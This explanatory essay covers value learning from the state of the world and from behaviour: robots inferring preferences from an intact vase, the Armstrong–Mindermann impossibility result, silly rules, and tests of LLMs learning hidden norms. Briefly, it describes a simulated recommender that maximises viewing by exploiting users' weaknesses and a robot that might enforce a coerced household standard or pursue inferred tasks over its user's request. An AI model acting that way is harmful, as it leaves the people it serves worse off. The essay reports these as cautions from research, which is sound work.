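In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine that Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to add that it shouldn't break the vase on the way. Alice has been using the room for some time and would probably have broken the vase by now if she didn't care about it, so the robot can infer that she wants it intact.

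To make this inference, the robot considers different preferences Alice might have and calculates how likely each would have been to leave the room as it is. Many histories could have led to the same room, so the robot adds up their probabilities:

P(room | preferences) = Σ P(history | preferences)

The sum covers every history that ends with the room in its present state. Each history consists of a starting state, Alice's actions and their results. As in the Bradley–Terry model, Shah and colleagues assume that Alice is exponentially more likely to choose better actions. They then search for the preferences that make the room's present state most probable.

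Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times. Each time she could take any of three equally short routes, one of which would knock over the vase. Of the 3^10 = 59,049 possible series of routes, 2^10 = 1,024 leave the vase intact. If Alice doesn't care about the vase, every series is equally likely, so the chance of finding it intact is 1,024/59,049, or 1.7%.

If she does care, and breaking the vase lowers a route's value by 3 units, she takes that route with probability e^−3 / (2 + e^−3), or 2.4%. The vase then survives all ten crossings 78% of the time.

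| | Chance of an intact vase if Alice doesn't care | Chance if she does | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crossing | 67% | 98% | 1.5 |
| Ten crossings | 1.7% | 78% | 45 |
| Ten crossings, vase not on any route | 100% | 100% | 1 |

A robot that began with even odds would, after ten crossings, be about 98% sure that Alice cares about the vase. If the vase stood in a corner that nobody passes, the robot would learn nothing from finding it intact. This example is simpler than the method of Shah and colleagues, in which Alice also plans several steps ahead.

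### Tests in simulated rooms

Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated grid worlds. They compared it with a robot that follows its instructions literally and with two robots designed to avoid side effects. One of these avoids any change to its surroundings, and the other avoids making situations unreachable that would have stayed reachable if it had done nothing.

| Task | Literal robot | Avoids change | Keeps options open | Infers Alice's preferences |
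|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to the door | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pick apples without instructions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Put a battery in the train, as instructed | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Put a battery in the train without instructions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid a vase that Alice had no reason to pass | No | Yes | Yes | No |

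The robot that avoids change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. The robot that infers preferences saw two apples in a basket that had been empty, concluded that Alice wanted apples there, and picked more. In the battery test, it saw that a battery was gone and the train was running. It correctly inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, but it also inferred that she disliked batteries, because either preference explains the missing battery equally well.

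The robot failed the last test because the researchers had given it Alice's starting position, and no sensible route from there went near the vase. When they withheld it, the robot's inference also included histories in which Alice started at the purple door and would have had to avoid the vase. The robot then avoided the vase in this test too.

The robot also needs to assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, almost any preferences could explain the room. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid, because a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence that Alice was careful not to break it. But it underestimates how much she wants apples, because picking only two in 100 steps suggests she didn't want them much.

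These worlds leave out much of the difficulty of a real home. The robot knew exactly how its world worked, and the researchers had listed the features that might matter, including the number of broken vases. The robot therefore did not have to solve Soares's problem of noticing a dimension that nobody thought to mention. The method also misses anything people value but did nothing to bring about, and Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air.

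### From grids to homes

Adding up every possible history is feasible only in a tiny world. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the full sum with a sample in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*. They trained neural networks to predict which action probably led to the present state and what state came before it. Repeating the prediction produces a plausible past. The system then simulates forward from that past using its current estimate of the person's preferences, and adjusts the estimate until the forward simulations resemble the backward ones. If the estimate wrongly includes a preference for breaking the vase, the forward simulations break it while the backward ones contain an intact vase, so the system corrects the estimate.

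They tested the method on simulated bodies such as a two-legged "cheetah". From a single snapshot of the cheetah balancing on its front leg, including its joint speeds, the system learned to balance fairly well, though it sometimes fell over. When the snapshots showed running, it scored 35% to 59% of what a system trained directly on the true goal scored. A much simpler method, which only rewards staying close to the snapshots, did better at running backward but could not learn to balance.

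Lindner and colleagues found the backward-guessing networks hard to train, and their snapshots came from a system that was already pursuing one goal well. A lived-in room is less clear evidence of what its occupant wants. They note that if Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, a robot can't tell how clean he would like it to be.

Newer systems can use a language model's general knowledge instead of simulating the past. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning* (2026) describes a small robot that sends camera images from a real home to such a model, which decides whether the robot should clean, wait or return to its dock. Someone watching a film may want quiet, for example, while a recently used kitchen may need cleaning before insects arrive. This approach needs no list of features, but it depends on what the model has learned from text and images,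 which also leave things out.

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested whether AI agents discover such unstated requirements. Each of their 205 scenarios combines a simple request with a hidden constraint, such as a privacy boundary or a user's accessibility needs, that the agent can find by exploring a simulated environment. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of the scenarios, though models newer than this February 2026 result may do better.

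### Why conduct alone cannot reveal preferences

A robot that infers Alice's preferences from an unbroken vase has to assume that she is reasonably good at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that no amount of observation can replace such an assumption. They divide a person into preferences R and a planner p, which turns preferences into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting conduct, π = p(R).

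Suppose the observer knows what Alice would do in every possible situation, and knows that she always walks around the vase. Several explanations fit:

- She wants the vase intact and acts sensibly.
- She wants it broken and always does the opposite of what would achieve her aims.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces the same actions whatever her preferences are.
- She wants only to perform exactly the actions she performs, so she never makes a mistake.

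All four predict the same conduct, so watching her for longer can't separate them. The second explanation comes from reversing both parts of the first. If the reversed planner −p treats any preferences as the original planner would treat their opposites, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

and the two minus signs cancel.

Scientists usually reject strange explanations because simpler ones fit the data as well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and show that simplicity doesn't rule out the strange explanations here. Reversing both parts adds almost nothing to the program's length, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first. The programs for the last two are near the minimum possible length, because a few lines of code can construct these explanations from the conduct.

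A realistic explanation is probably longer because it has to specify people's biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but don't prove it, and their whole result assumes a reasonable programming language. Even without this claim, a system that relied on simplicity couldn't tell a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

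Rambachan's closely related result is that nobody can separate judges' aims from their mistakes without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that Alice tends to choose what is better for her. If they assumed that she tends to choose what is worse, the calculation for ten crossings would favor, by 45 to 1, the conclusion that she wants the vase broken.

This is less discouraging than it sounds, because nobody seriously believes that Alice is perfectly self-defeating. People interpret each other's conduct all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which preferences are likely and which actions are sensible. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples, such as that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults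 is probably angry, that this is not a good thing, and that moral values matter more than tastes. Such assumptions seem too trivial to state, and Gorman and Armstrong consider it impractical to write a complete list by hand.

A language model may have learned many of these assumptions from text in which people judge each other's mistakes. That would make the theorem less of an obstacle in practice, but the model could still miss assumptions that writers leave out. Asking people what they want does not avoid the theorem, because answering is also conduct, and a system has to assume that people mean what they say.

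Ordinary weaknesses are the harder cases in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the usual assumption that mistakes are random fails when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly. A system that assumes random mistakes will infer that a woman who smokes every day wants to smoke, even if she has been trying to quit for years. They cite Owain Evans and colleagues, who infer preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. Such a system could allow for the possibility that she wants to quit, but only because its designers included the right bias.

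Gorman and Armstrong also simulated the harm of confusing conduct with preferences. Their recommendation system chose one video a day for each user, and users were more likely to finish videos that matched either their tastes or their weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. A system that was given both and maximized viewing got users to finish about 77% of its videos, compared with about 46% for one that chose what users would enjoy most. By the simulation's measure, the first system left users worse off than if they had done something else, while the second left them better off. These results follow from how the researchers set up the simulation, but they illustrate how a system can predict conduct well and still leave people worse off.

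### Orderly rooms that nobody chose

The state of a room also depends on what its occupants could do. A family may keep its house at 58 degrees all winter because it can't afford more heat. A robot that assumes the family could have turned up the thermostat will infer that they like the cold. The calculation is the same as for the vase, but the robot has included histories that the family couldn't have chosen.

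Coercion is harder to detect. A house may be spotless because one person in it fears another's temper. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the surroundings as the work of one person, although in any realistic setting many people act at once and constrain each other. A robot that made this assumption would conclude that the whole household loves cleanliness, and might help enforce the standard of cleanliness.

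Mistaking a habit for a preference usually does less harm. Someone may keep the forks in an inconvenient drawer only because they put them there on moving day. A robot that infers a preference for that drawer is wrong about the reason, but it should still put the forks back there because that is where their owner will look for them.

It is therefore safer for a robot to infer from its surroundings what to leave alone than what to pursue. Leaving the thermostat alone doesn't make the family any colder, but a robot that aimed to keep houses at 58 degrees would. Shah and colleagues have a related doubt about robots that take on inferred tasks such as picking apples, since a robot might do these instead of what its user asked for.

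### Rules with no practical purpose

Some conduct makes sense only as following a rule. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) consider an AI system that learns to make arrows by watching the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke every part over a fire, including the feathers, and use only dark feathers. On nine trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine.

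A system that assumed the men were trying to make effective arrows might leave out the smoked feathers and use whatever colors were available, which would break the community's rules. The evidence that these are rules is how the Awá treat the one man who makes his arrows differently. His are much longer and have bright feathers, and the others mock him. He is also the only man who doesn't socialize with the rest of the village.

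Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, as with many dress codes. Following an important rule, such as a speed limit, does bring such a benefit. Silly rules can still be meaningful to the people who follow them. Awá feathers, for example, have religious significance.

They argue that silly rules survive because enforcing them helps members of a group judge whether others would defend them against cheating or harm. Serious violations may be rare, but every dress code or greeting gives members another chance to see whether bystanders enforce the group's rules.

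Suppose belonging to a group is worthwhile only if more than half its members enforce the rules, and 60% of them do. A newcomer who has seen ten cases can estimate that share only to within about 15 percentage points (one standard error), which isn't precise enough to tell 60% from 50%. If nine out of ten rules are silly, the newcomer sees 100 cases in the same time, and the error falls to about 5 points.

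Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents who could leave if membership no longer seemed worthwhile. When the agents suddenly became unsure how many others were enforcers, groups with many silly rules survived better, as long as the rules were easy to follow. When the share of enforcers really had fallen too low, these groups broke up sooner, which was better for their members. When the agents already knew the share, silly rules were only a burden. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extended the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. These simulations show that silly rules can have this function, but not that human customs arose because of it.

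A value learner can discover a rule that everyone takes for granted by seeing it enforced, but enforcement doesn't show how much the rule matters. A system that gave equal weight to every rule it saw enforced would do well in normal times. In an emergency, when it couldn't follow them all, it might be as likely to break a safety rule as the dress code.

### Newcomers and hidden rules

*Reading the Room*, by Wynn, Satija and colleagues, tested whether language models can learn a silly rule from other agents' conduct. A newcomer, the small model Gemma 3 4B, joined two agents running on GPT-5 nano to discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. The established agents followed a hidden rule, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or writing "drendal" instead of "and". When the newcomer's message followed the rule, they shared their reasoning, which helped the newcomer answer correctly. Otherwise,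 they replied only "No response."

Most of the 48 rules were too arbitrary for a model to have learned from its training text. The newcomer mostly watched the others at first and participated more as the 50 questions went on.

Given only a memory of its last ten discussions, the newcomer rarely followed the rule and answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. A much stronger Claude Sonnet model didn't solve the problem. This version had instructions to re-establish dialogue if others were unwilling to engage, but they did not mention that a hidden rule might be the reason. It may therefore have failed partly because it didn't look for a rule, much like the models that handed a cook a dirty mug until they saw a list of norms.

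The researchers then added a module that rewrote the newcomer's messages before it sent them. They tried four designs:

- *Direct Edit* rewrites a message to match patterns in the others' conversations.
- *Infer + Edit* first describes the rule in words and then applies the description.
- *Theory of Mind* keeps track of what each agent seems to believe and expect.
- *Contrastive* compares messages that followed the rule with messages that met a refusal.

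All four helped, but unevenly. Direct Edit did best on average, producing messages that followed the rule 61% of the time. Infer + Edit managed 63% on Gemma 4 31B but only 6% on the smaller Qwen3 8B. Modules followed rules about inserting a symbol or phrase 61% of the time, but rules about using a word an exact number of times only 17%. Some of these failures were probably due to trouble counting rather than trouble discovering the rule. But Direct Edit on Qwen3 8B also had uneven results on two equally simple rules that required no counting. It began messages with the made-up word "gramblix" 62% of the time when the rule required it, and with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time.

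In the next experiment, agents also had personal habits that nobody enforced. The modules copied these along with the rule, and those that followed the rule best also copied the most habits. In one case, the rule was to include a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module identified this rule but also inferred that every message needed a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish".

Direct Edit's copying is weak evidence of a failure to understand rules, because it was instructed to match the patterns in its input. Copying by the other modules is better evidence, because they were instructed to find the rule. The two that focused most on the community's reactions still copied, though somewhat less.

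Finally, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave the agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying a habit left less room for anything else. A newcomer that understood the rule could have dropped the sonnet and kept the emoji. Instead, accuracy and rule-following fell steeply for nearly all the modules. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model the researchers used in the modules, both fell by more than half. Children also copy pointless actions, but the paper cites experiments in which preschoolers copied fewer of them when copying had a downside.

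The modules ran on small and medium-sized models, and a leading model from late 2026 might do better. Still, the experiment isolates a problem that any system learning from conduct will face, because people's habits and their rules look alike until someone breaks one. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, had more success with simulated agents built to assume that most others comply with a shared set of norms while pursuing their own desires. The agents infer the norms from compliance and violations. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it lets the agents attribute some conduct to personal wishes instead of norms.

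### Values implicit in everyday tasks

Ordinary choices can also reveal unstated values. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Pickering and colleagues (2025) gave 30 small tasks to 100 American crowdworkers and six language models. Each model did every task 100 times. The instructions never mentioned values, but in each task some value could affect the result.

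| Task | Crowdworkers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Bought fruit at a farmers' market for $50 instead of at a chain store for $45 | 76% | Claude 100%, the other five at most 5% |
| Paid $15 instead of $12.50 for a battery from a shop that doesn't sell customers' data | 70% | 100% for all six |
| Chose the flight with the lowest emissions at a higher price | 28% | 0% to about 50% |
| Average restaurant tip | 19.1% | 9.0% to 18.9% |
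| Suggested English as the next language for a Spanish speaker | 56% | 0% for all six |

At least some models differed significantly from the crowdworkers on each of the 30 tasks, and all six did on 21 of them. The models also differed from each other on 27 tasks. Rewording the instructions usually changed little. Reordering the options changed the models' choices substantially, but never made them resemble the crowdworkers'. When the researchers specified that the setting was Japan, where tipping is considered rude, the models tipped only slightly less.

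Part of the difference comes from comparing 100 people with 100 runs of one model. A single person would probably also buy fruit in the same place nearly every time, and would look very different from a varied group. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The crowdworkers weren't spending their own money, so they may have made more admirable choices than they would in a real shop.

The choices are also ambiguous evidence of values. Someone may pay $5 more at a farmers' market to support local growers, to get fresher fruit, or to make a good impression on the researchers. GPT-3.5's 9% tips may reflect bad information about customs rather than stinginess.

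Arunasalam and colleagues argue that an assistant should learn what its own user prefers, by asking or from past choices, rather than copy the average person. Even if 60% of people would choose a greener product, the assistant should find out whether its user would. The models they tested rarely asked anything. Learning from past choices would spare users the questions, but a traveler who always takes the cheapest flight may not care about emissions or may be unable to afford a more expensive ticket. An assistant that knows only the bookings can't tell these two travelers apart, so when an employer is paying, it will choose wrongly for one of them.
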